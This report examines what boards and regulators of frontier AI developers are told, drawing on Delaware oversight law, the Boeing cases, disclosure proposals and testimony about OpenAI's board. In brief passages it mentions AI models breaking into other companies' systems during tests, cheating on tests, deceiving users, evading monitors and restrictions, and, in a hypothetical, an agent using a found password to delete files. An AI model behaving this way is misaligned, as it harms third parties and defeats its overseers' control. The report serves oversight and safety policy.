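# What boards and regulators are told about frontier AI development

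## Who oversees frontier AI developers, and how information reaches them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their overseers are bodies outside management with a duty or power to supervise them, such as boards of directors, regulators and legislatures. Overseers depend on the developer for most of what they know, and they sometimes learn of important events late. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when the company released ChatGPT in November 2022, later said that the board learned of the release from Twitter.

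### The overseers and their powers

The board of directors is the overseer closest to management. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves large spending, and can order management to delay a release or halt a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Boards delegate much of the detailed work to small committees of directors, which examine subjects such as safety or accounts and report back. Anthropic has also set up a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect directors to its board. Trustees act through the board. If they think it is ignoring a danger, they can change who sits on it, and the new directors can then instruct management.

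Regulators work from outside the company, and aviation shows what a specialist regulator can do. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), a Delaware Court of Chancery judgment, describes how a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at 15,000 feet in January 2024. Within hours, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 aircraft. It then opened a special audit of Boeing and capped 737 MAX production at 38 planes a month.

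No US federal agency has a comparable statute for AI. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that Congress has passed no law aimed specifically at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, so federal agencies rely on general powers. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deceiving consumers, for instance by concealing a known security weakness. The Justice Department can bring fraud or computer-crime charges. The European Union does have a law written for general AI models, with fines for breaking it.

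State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their states and ask courts for penalties. In California, AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue must publish how they assess the risk that their technology could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Attorneys general also supervise charities, including the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

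Legislatures summon witnesses, demand documents and change the law, but rarely intervene in a single release. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill before Congress that would require developers to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. They also describe a proposal that would let the Commerce Secretary seek evidence of a company's precautions.

### Who first learns of a problem

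The engineers and researchers who run a model's training are the first to notice when something goes wrong. They monitor measurements of the training run and read samples of the model's output. During reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores, they may find that it has learned to cheat or to go outside the systems it is supposed to use. Only a few employees know this at first, and most of them have no regular contact with a board member.

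Testing involves the developer's evaluation staff and sometimes evaluators from other organisations whom the developer has given access. Harm to third parties can begin during testing. Anthropic has reported that some of its Claude models broke into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to Merken and Scarcella, a US company may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour found in a test if the test causes no data breach, consumer harm or loss to investors.

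Many developers then use the model in their own work, for example to write code. This internal deployment can start months before a release, or happen without one. Because there are no customers to report problems, the first people to see them are the employees who work with the model and the security team that monitors the company's networks.

After external deployment, when a model is available to customers or the public, customers, journalists, outside researchers and victims may notice a fault before the company's own safety staff do. An overseer can then compare their accounts with the developer's. That comparison is seldom possible before release, when a board could still hold the model back without taking anything away from customers.

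### Five channels out of management

AI developers seldom publish their board papers. Boeing's board papers became public because shareholders used a Delaware statute to obtain the company's books and records before suing its directors. Zurn's account of those papers describes in detail how information moves upward in a company with a dangerous product, and gives examples of all five channels by which information leaves management.

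Management chooses the measures in its periodic reports to the board and decides how serious each item looks. Boeing's managers updated the board on safety and quality risks at every meeting, gave it a wider safety briefing twice a year, and reported annually to the audit committee on compliance risks. One recurring item was "stamping", in which employees certify a manufacturing step as complete. In 2022 managers rated allegations of improper stamping a moderate risk and described their plans to correct it. In 2023 they reported that the rate of noncompliance had held steady since 2021 and that their efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Directors have only management's word for such figures unless they question the managers who present them, compare them with last year's, or send an auditor to check them.

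A company sends an incident notice after an event, usually under a deadline. Boeing's rule was that directors should hear of significant safety incidents within 24 hours of the company learning of them, or as soon as reasonably practicable. The company decides whether an event falls under the rule, and often when the deadline period begins. US Securities and Exchange Commission rules give a public company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident, counted from when the company decides that the incident is material to investors. Governments may also hear late, as the Australian government did from OpenAI in 2026. If there is a victim, the overseer can check the notice against the victim's account. After a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, there is usually nobody outside the company who could contradict the company's account.

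When an overseer requests information, the company chooses how to word its answer and which documents to provide. A subpoena or a penalty for false statements makes the answer more reliable, but the overseer still has to know what to ask for. Boeing's directors learned from compliance reports in 2022 and 2023 that the FAA had sent letters of investigation and notices of formal action, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what these were about. Some of the FAA's actions since 2019 concerned Boeing's policy on removing parts. The door plug that blew off in 2024 had left the factory without four bolts that workers had removed, and there was no record of the removal. If the board had asked to see the FAA's letters, it might have learned of the concerns about removing parts.

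In a direct examination, an auditor, inspector or evaluator chooses what to look at, within the access that the law or the company grants. The FAA's special audit of Boeing took about two months and ended with 97 alleged instances of noncompliance. Members of the safety committee of Boeing's board joined an inspection of the factory thirteen days after the accident. When an outside evaluator examines an AI model, the developer commonly decides which version the evaluator sees, for how long, and how much of the result can be published. A second examiner needs similar access to check the findings.

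When employees disclose information themselves, they, rather than management, choose what to tell and whether to tell a director, a regulator or a newspaper. They may fear retaliation, and they may know only part of the story or have misread it, so the recipient usually needs documents or an examination to confirm the account. Companies also run internal lines for such concerns, which give management back some control over what is passed on. Boeing had a confidential programme called Speak Up, and in December 2023 managers told the safety committee that it had received fewer reports than the year before. The drop could mean that employees had fewer concerns or that fewer of them were willing to speak. In their complaint, the shareholders also included individual accounts of retaliation against whistleblowers, but they did not allege that the board knew of them.

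### Why the power to act is not enough

AI developers know much more about their work than their overseers do, a gap that economists call information asymmetry. It exists for several reasons. Managers work on the models every day, while most directors have other jobs and meet a few times a year. Regulators may lack staff who could interpret a technical result even if they received it. An overseer who receives no reports also cannot tell whether nothing has happened or whether nobody has reported it.

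This gap can make strong powers useless when they would do the most good. The FAA already had the authority to ground aircraft before January 2024, but it didn't ground any over their door plugs until one came off in flight, because the workers who closed that plug had made no record of it and no inspector had checked it. Boeing's senior managers had no report to pass on either. A reporting duty therefore does little for an overseer if employees never record the event.

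Unlike a missing door plug on an aircraft, a fault in an AI model may go unnoticed, and researchers have documented models that tried to deceive users or evade restrictions on their use. A board can withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers, but once the company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

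Sending overseers everything would not solve the problem, because they can miss a serious warning among many routine ones. Boeing's lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is" when they defended the company's directors.

### The duty of directors to inform themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law obliges their directors to make some effort of their own to stay informed. This duty is named after Caremark, a health-care company that went through a four-year federal investigation into alleged violations of law by its employees. Shareholders sued the directors, and the court had to decide whether the resulting settlement was fair. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, reasoned that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for bringing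 them information, including information about compliance with the law. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable. Allen found that the Caremark directors appeared to have followed procedures to inform themselves.

Later courts treated a breach of this duty as disloyalty, which is more serious than carelessness. A Delaware company may excuse its directors in advance from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith. Shareholders therefore have to show that directors knew they were not doing their job. They can do this by showing that the board never set up a reporting system, or that it consciously ignored what came through the one it had.

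For more than two decades shareholders rarely got far with such claims, but the Delaware Supreme Court strengthened their position in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, had a listeria outbreak in 2015. It recalled all its products, closed all its plants for a time and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A lower court dismissed the claim against its directors, and the Supreme Court revived it. Under the ruling's central passage, reproduced in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), a court may infer that directors did not act in good faith if the board made no effort to stay informed of a compliance issue "intrinsically critical" to the business.

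In *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed shareholders to proceed with a claim against Boeing's directors over their oversight of aircraft safety. Two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for airplane safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that managers had no standing instruction to report on it. They also alleged that managers had seen warning signs that never reached the directors. The court let the claim proceed on the grounds that the directors had set up no system for safety information and had then failed to heed the first crash as a warning. It dismissed the claim against the company's officers. The court ruled only on whether the case could go forward, and the parties settled before trial. The settlement included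 a payment of $237.5 million to Boeing, a board committee for aerospace safety, new reporting requirements and at least three directors with relevant expertise, among other reforms.

Those reforms produced most of the reports described above, and they protected the directors when shareholders sued again over the door plug. On 13 August 2026 Zurn, who had also decided the 2021 case, dismissed the new claim. The directors had discussed airplane safety at every board meeting, and their safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders filled 95 pages with warnings from board papers, but the judge did not accept that receiving many reports of risk shows bad faith. To count as a red flag, a warning has to alert directors to a violation of law or an approaching disaster, and it has to resemble the disaster that followed.

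Even a board with a weak record has considerable protection. The claim belongs to the company, so shareholders must normally ask the board to bring it. To sue without asking, they need specific facts showing that at least half the directors could not judge the matter impartially, usually because they would probably be liable themselves. Shareholders must gather these facts before they can question anyone under oath. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, a law firm's note on the August ruling, that bad faith remains difficult to plead even after highly publicized events.

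Delaware judges also distinguish the risk of breaking the law from ordinary business risks, which they leave almost entirely to the directors' judgement. In a 2022 decision that Zurn cites, the court observed that no Delaware court had ever held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk. Boeing works under detailed federal safety rules, so a safety failure there is often also a breach of law. Few such rules yet apply to the training or internal use of an AI model. A board that knew little about a dangerous training run might therefore have broken no duty that a Delaware court would enforce, unless the run violated a statute such as California's.

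## What overseers need to know about training, deployment and incidents

Under Delaware law, directors should have a system that brings them information, but they decide what it reports. There is no standard list of what AI developers should report. Since 2024, researchers and an industry body have published several proposals for what developers should disclose, and to whom. Most concern disclosure to regulators and governments. A board needs largely the same facts and can often act on them earlier, because it does not need a statute to authorize each request.

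Between them, the proposals cover the following items, each of which an overseer would need for a particular decision.

| Stage | What the overseer needs to know | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Planned dates, computing power and data | Whether a legal threshold applies, and when to have evaluators ready |
| Training | Expected capabilities, and how close they come to a danger threshold | Whether to approve the run |
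| Training | Protection of the data centre and the model's weights | Whether to delay the run until security improves |
| Training | Planned tests, who will carry them out and how long they will have | Whether to require more testing |
| Training | Results that would halt the run, and who can halt it | Whether to leave that decision to management |
| Deployment | Which model the company uses, since when, and how it differs from released models | Whether earlier safety assessments still apply |
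| Deployment | The model's tasks and permissions, and the staff who can use it | Whether to restrict access |
| Deployment | Safeguards, and the results of attempts to defeat them | Whether the model may work unsupervised |
| Deployment | Changes since the last tests | Whether to order new tests |
| Incident | What happened, and how and when staff found out | Whether the company's monitoring is adequate |
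| Incident | The people, companies and systems affected | Whom to warn |
| Incident | Which records survive | Whether to order their preservation or send an investigator |
| Incident | What the company has fixed, and how it tested the repair | Whether to let the model back into use |

### Before and during a training run

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training, as appropriate. They also promised to be open with the public about how they did this, and to share details too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, turned these promises into eight items that a company would disclose before a training run. The company would say when it expects to start and finish,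 how much computing power it will use, what data it will train on and how capable it expects the model to be. It would also describe the data centre, its security measures, its plans for monitoring the model during training, and the people who will test it.

Some facts about a training run help overseers prepare. A government testing body that knows when the run will end can keep staff free for that month. If it knows that the training data include biological sequences, it can bring in people who know how to test whether the model can help with biological weapons. A board that learns before the run that outside testers will have only a week can ask management for more time while the schedule is still flexible.

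Other items let an overseer check the company's account for consistency. Scaling laws are fairly regular relationships that researchers have found between a model's performance and the computing power and data that go into it. Belfield points out that a training run's length, computing power, data and expected capabilities should therefore fit together. If a company plans its largest run yet but predicts no new capabilities, an overseer has reason to ask why. However, the company supplies all four figures, so a careful one could make them agree. The data centre is easier to check from outside, because satellite images can show gas turbines or a connection to a nearby power plant.

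Training can produce surprises, and Belfield wants companies to explain how they would notice them and ensure that training continues only while the risks stay below the companies' own thresholds. An overseer can hold management to this more easily if the company has stated before the run which result would stop it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that every developer name a person who can stop a training run, state what would trigger the decision, and say whether it would hold if competitors carried on. They also ask for evidence that someone has used or tested this power. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge the most informative figure, because a successful early challenge may make a stop unnecessary.

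Belfield would give some recipients more information than others. The public would learn only whether a company considers its security good enough to meet its commitments, while its home government would learn which measures it has taken. Competitors could use dates, computing power and data to guess at a company's costs and release plans, and Belfield gives the arguments for publishing these details and for keeping them secret without choosing between them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), would give details of current and upcoming training runs only to governments. Information about test results, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed information of their own.

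### Why outsiders cannot see internal deployment

Even with a full description of a training run, overseers know little about what the company does with the model afterwards. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model. The version employees use may also be more dangerous than the one customers get. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and they may let a model change code or start training runs on the company's own computers.

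*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how European and American laws and bills deal with AI models used inside the companies that develop them. Many legal duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and some laws exempt research. A model that writes code for its successor is doing both research and ordinary work, so it may be unclear whether the exemption applies. California and New York do mention models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word.

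The paper also argues that periodic assessments may not keep up with a model that its developer changes every day. In its example, a company assesses an internal system in January. Throughout February, engineers train the system further, connect it to new tools and give it new work. By March the system's capabilities may be substantially different, but the company has reported nothing because it judged each change too small to matter.

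Kwon and Casper's most serious objection is that a regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company's activity before demanding its records, but cannot establish this for an internal model without facts that only the developer has. These include the computing power used to train the model, its capabilities and its uses. The regulator cannot compel the developer to hand them over until it has established that the law applies.

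The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill of 2025, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and weights from covered developers, but the department would have to know whom to ask. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only when the model left the developer's custody. A company could use a powerful model internally for years, in breach of the law, and the department might never find out unless an employee reported it or the company released the model.

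This problem is worst when regulators have never heard of the developer. They know that OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, and a compulsory register such as New York's can identify other developers. But a register of companies does not list the models each company uses, so regulators still may not know what to request. A board can demand any document from management without having to establish jurisdiction, but it too must know that a model exists before it can ask about it.

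If companies had to report without being asked, regulators would not need to know beforehand what to ask about, provided that the law was clear about when the duty begins. Kwon and Casper consider two kinds of trigger. The duty could depend on what the model does, for instance whether the company relies on its work or lets it into sensitive systems. That would track the danger fairly well, but regulators would depend on the company's own description. Alternatively, the duty could begin once the company has used a certain amount of computing power to run the model. Regulators could check this more easily, though it would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

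### A proposed report on internal use

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed list of what a report on internal deployments should contain. The list includes models that customers can also use, if the developer gives those models privileged tasks such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure. A public model can do more damage inside the company than outside if employees give it access to the systems that train its successor.

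Their questions fall under four headings:

- **Capabilities.** How does the internal model relate to the company's public ones, and where is it much more capable, for example in hacking? How does it score on a few benchmarks of AI research and software engineering? What share of the computing power that the company spends on running models internally goes to it?
- **Usage.** What tasks does the model do, and does it work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What proportion of the changes to the company's training systems does a human expert review, and how?
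- **Safety mitigations.** How does the company monitor and restrict the model? Have its staff tried to make the model fool the monitors? How does the model do on tests of misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue goals that its developer did not intend?
- **Governance.** Which uses does the company forbid, and roughly how many employees have access? What behaviour would worry it, and what would it do in response? How often does it review these rules?

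Anthropic has disclosed, for example, that it set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before it deployed Mythos Preview widely inside the company. Its directors could have asked whether that was enough time.

Because companies may not answer everything at once, Charnock and colleagues pick four priorities that they expect to bring large benefits with little burden or risk. These are the behaviour the company watches for and how it plans to respond, how the model's capabilities differ from those of public models, the safeguards, and the share of changes to training systems that humans review. The priorities leave out the model's tasks and how long it works alone. An overseer with only these four items would know what safeguards exist but would find it hard to judge whether they suit the work. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how long each internal deployment had been running but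 left the question out of their list as less important, though the start date matters a good deal to anyone reconstructing an incident.

Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report on internal use to a chapter in the document that accompanies a new release, because some internal work never leads to a release. A company would report whenever its internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. Regulators and trusted outside evaluators would receive a confidential version, fuller than the public summary, which would leave out sensitive details.

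They take their definition of a significant change from Delaney and colleagues, who base their reports on a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that using the model is acceptably safe. The argument covers whether a model, or an employee misusing it, has the ability, inclination and opportunity to cause serious harm. If new evidence seriously weakens the argument, the company would send a comprehensive update within 14 days. A safety case that relies on the model's lack of ability is the most likely to become outdated, since models keep improving. Delaney and colleagues also want each report to include the strongest arguments against its conclusions and explain any evidence it omits, so overseers can tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment.

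The company would still decide whether its own safety case had failed, the weakness Kwon and Casper find in existing laws. The 90-day deadline limits how long a wrong decision can stay hidden, but it does not show whether the report is accurate. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check. They think the developer has little incentive to do so, because its written claims could later embarrass it. That seems too optimistic for internal models, because outsiders may never obtain the evidence that would contradict those claims.

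### After an incident

If an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, enters the wrong computer system, an overseer needs to know why before judging the repair. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) look for causes in how the developer built the system, the circumstances in which it worked, and the agent's own errors of understanding or judgement. In one of their examples, an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to an attacker. The developer could filter what the agent reads more carefully or block it from such pages, and an overseer may want both.

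Investigators can test these explanations only if they have detailed records. Ezell and colleagues ask for logs of the agent's activity, system documentation and information about the tools it used. The logs can include the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping tests. Public databases of AI incidents rarely include such material, because they rely on voluntary reports and companies consider it sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what a company should include in its report from what it should keep for investigators who ask.

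Some evidence of an incident disappears quickly. An agent may act on a message or document that exists only while it is running, and a company that waits for a request before saving evidence may have nothing left to hand over. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents with AI agents, proposes that the developer describe the whole sequence of steps that led to the incident and how much freedom the agent had along the way. The developer would also collect message histories, execution logs and a record of connected systems, and keep logs for at least six months.

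How soon a company should report is more contentious. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it warns that early deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the cause by then. The concern is reasonable. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering in April 2025, the company at first had only a hypothesis about why. But an overseer can decide whom to warn without knowing the cause, so companies could report the known facts within days and explain the cause later.

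The Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Incident response means containing an event while it unfolds. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority, usually under a legal duty. Information sharing is a continuing and usually voluntary exchange. The Forum's members agreed to one in March 2025 that covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear that something they share voluntarily will trigger a legal duty.

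One industry body, whose members are the companies that a reporting duty would bind, would leave near misses mostly to voluntary sharing. People outside a company usually don't see its near misses. Kolt and colleagues include near misses among the information that developers should give to governments. Delaney and colleagues want periodic reports to include any worrying behaviour by an internal model, even if it did little harm, and they deliberately set a low threshold for inclusion. The periodic report seems the better place for most near misses, because the regulator would learn of them without having to treat each one as an emergency.

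### A hypothetical model from March to August

In this hypothetical example, a developer finishes training a model in March. In May its engineers start using the model as a coding agent on the company's servers. On 10 June the agent finds another team's password, enters a server unrelated to its task and deletes some files. The engineers discover this the same day. They repair the safeguards in July, and the company releases the model in August.

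One overseer receives a report only when the company releases a model. Another receives a quarterly report on internal use, and notice of any unauthorised access within 15 days of its discovery.

| Month | What happens | Overseer with reports only at release | Overseer with quarterly reports and incident notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Training ends | Knows nothing | Receives a quarterly report, which does not mention the model because nobody is using it yet |
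| April | The company tests the model | Knows nothing | Knows nothing about the model |
| May | Internal use begins | Knows nothing | Knows nothing about the model |
| June | The agent enters the server | Knows nothing | Receives the incident notice by 25 June, and on 30 June the first report on the model's tasks, permissions and safeguards |
| July | The company repairs the safeguards | Knows nothing | Can ask about the incident and the repair, though no new report is due |
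| August | The company releases the model | Receives a report on the released version, perhaps without the incident | Receives the same report and can compare it with what the company wrote in June |

An overseer that receives quarterly reports and notices can act in June. A board can suspend the agent's work, order staff to keep the logs and make the August release depend on a successful repair. A regulator may only be able to ask questions, but it can do so while the engineers still remember what happened. An overseer without these reports and notices starts in August, after three months of internal use. The report it receives may describe only the customer version, which never had access to the company's servers, so the company could leave out the incident without writing anything false.

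Even the better-informed overseer first hears of the model because it has done something wrong. Under Charnock and colleagues' rule, the company would have reported in May, when its internal use of the model changed. Under Belfield's list, the overseer would have known about the training run before it began, and could have asked in April what the company planned to do with the finished model.

The June notice also depends on the engineers recognising what they have found. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. If the example had a similar delay, the 15 days would begin in August and the notice might arrive after the release. An overseer needs to know both when staff first saw signs of trouble and when the company decided it had an incident.

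### Objections to disclosure

Companies have real trade secrets to protect. A rival that learned of a new training run could bring forward its own release. Charnock and colleagues add that news of a large shift of computing power to internal research could make competitors speed up their own research. Most proposals would therefore give the public a summary and regulators the details. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply this tiered approach to records of important decisions. A supervisor would read the full record. The company could classify its contents, but the public would still learn that the record exists, who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened.

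Tiers also make a report less likely to help an attacker. Delaney and colleagues would put the defences against dishonest employees in a confidential annex, because a description of the monitoring could show an employee how to evade it. They also advise companies to consider whether a misbehaving AI model could read the report. But confidentiality moves part of the risk to the recipient. A regulator that collects such reports from every developer becomes a target itself and needs correspondingly strong security.

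A confidential summary may still be wrong. Kwon and Casper criticise California and New York for requiring summaries of internal risks without the underlying test data or any independent way to verify them. They suggest that regulators should also receive the data and methods, citing banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, where regulators examine confidential material without publishing it. Companies have begun to allow similar outside scrutiny voluntarily. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report. An overseer that can ask for the evidence behind any statement would not have to inspect everything, because the company would have to be able to support every statement it makes.

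The cost of reporting is uncertain. Belfield argues that companies already have the information about their training runs and that documenting it would cost little compared with the run itself. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the expense to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models, but they did not estimate the amount. Delaney and colleagues would reduce the work by letting companies report on their riskiest internal model, reuse recent tests and send a short update when little has changed.

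The number of reports depends on what counts as an incident. The Frontier Model Forum warns that too broad a definition hides serious cases among trivial ones, while too vague a definition leads companies to report different things. A regulator could begin with a narrow definition, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's systems or theft of a model's weights, and widen it once it has the staff to handle more reports. Until then, near misses and minor faults could go into the quarterly reports. Kolt and colleagues think governments still have to build the necessary expertise.

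Kolt and colleagues warn that a company that must report its test results may test less thoroughly, and that its reports could expose it to lawsuits. They suggest giving companies that report legal protection and omitting their names from reports shared with other developers. Regulators would still see the names, and deliberate misreporting would bring penalties. Such protection would remove one reason to avoid testing, but a company that expects bad results might still prefer not to have them on record. An overseer can counter this by asking before training which tests the company plans to run, and later asking for the results of each.

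## What OpenAI's board was not told in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him five days later. They said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Former directors and executives gave several under oath in 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor. They described four kinds of failure: being told nothing, being told late, being told that a safety procedure had been followed when it had not, and being told something different from what their colleagues were told.

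No court has decided whether the trial witnesses' accounts of the board are true. Musk had accused Altman and OpenAI of turning a charity into a business for private gain. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury decided that he had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. The witnesses did risk prosecution if they lied, and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge them.

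### A board that depended on its chief executive

OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and its directors answered to no shareholders because a nonprofit has no owners. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, told the jury that a nonprofit's directors oversee its officers rather than manage the organisation themselves. According to Piedmont Exedra, he added that they may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. OpenAI's board therefore had the usual powers of a board over releases and over Altman's job.

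Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that this structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the directors informed. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes her as telling the court that the directors had little confidence that the information they received let them make informed decisions.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outside members were Helen Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met, and that he did not think Toner attended every meeting in person. They had few chances to hear about a problem from the engineers working on it.

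Sutskever also said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but did not think it feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. The board had the power to dismiss Altman throughout this period, but removal became feasible only after several of those directors left.

### The launch of ChatGPT

Toner repeated under oath that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) quote her in The Verge's trial coverage. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had expressed "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. This was the first concern about Altman that Zilis raised inside the company.

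Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. OpenAI's lawyers also pointed out contradictions between her testimony and her earlier messages. But her account of the launch agrees with Toner's and McCauley's.

The launch arguably did not need the board's approval. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a free "research preview", and it used a model from a series that outside software developers could already use. If management expected a minor release, it had no more reason to seek approval than for any other demonstration. This is a weaker justification for telling the directors nothing, since a short email would have been enough.

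A board that is not told about a launch cannot ask questions about it. If the directors had known, they might well have let the launch go ahead, but they could also have asked how OpenAI had tested the chatbot and how it would detect misuse, and delayed the release if the answers were poor.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Altman, rather than OpenAI, legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young AI companies. Toner said in 2024 that he had not told the board this. McCauley complained more broadly in her testimony that Altman had failed to disclose possible conflicts of interest.

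Altman testified that he never received money from the fund. He said he was its general partner, the party that controls a fund, only temporarily, because he was the only member of the executive team without shares in OpenAI (Lopatto, 2026). He also told the court that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and had stayed out of decisions where appropriate (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Altman's answer about the money does not settle whether the directors knew he owned the fund. The omission may have done OpenAI little harm if he made nothing from the fund, but an owner can have an interest in the success of the companies a fund supports even if he takes no profit. Directors who knew of the arrangement could have asked for written terms and a date by which he would give up control, or chosen another owner.

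Directors could question a conflict more easily when they knew about it. Zilis testified that she was concerned about a possible deal with Helion because the nuclear energy company, in which Altman and Brockman had both invested, had no product yet. Altman testified that his Helion stake was worth nearly $2 billion, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*.

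### Three changes to GPT-4

A joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft, the Deployment Safety Board, reviewed models before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives this account. It summarizes an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, who interviewed insiders, and is weaker evidence than testimony under oath.

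Altman's general answer is that there were misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). That could be true here, since an executive might confuse a review in progress with a finished one. Even an honest mistake would have misled the directors about two of the three enhancements.

A false assurance can be worse for a board than silence, because directors who hear nothing about a safety review may ask whether one took place, but will probably move on if they are told the model passed. If the directors had known that two enhancements lacked approval, they could have held those two back. Instead of relying on Altman's word, they could have asked for the committee's written decision on each enhancement.

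Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had given her a similar assurance about a later model, saying that OpenAI's legal department had decided it did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she answered no. She also described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related".

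Musk's lawyer argued that OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, but Murati's testimony does not establish that. Sutskever gave the independent directors screenshots about the dispute, but said under oath that he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Schizer told the jury that if the allegation was true, a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

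### GPT-4 in India

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She thought the company needed to make a habit of following its safety procedures before the technology became more powerful, though she did not think this model posed a huge risk.

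TechCrunch describes the deployment as one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman. Campbell was an employee, not a director, so her evidence about the missed review is stronger than her evidence about what Altman told the board. Microsoft carried out the deployment, and OpenAI's managers may not have known about it immediately.

If the directors had known beforehand, they could have asked Microsoft to wait for the review. Afterwards they could find out who had allowed the deployment, require managers to bring them any future exception, and ask Microsoft to suspend the service. Late notice also makes it harder for a board to object, because weeks without an accident can seem to justify the decision to deploy without the review, although nobody knew beforehand that it would turn out well.

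### Different accounts for different people

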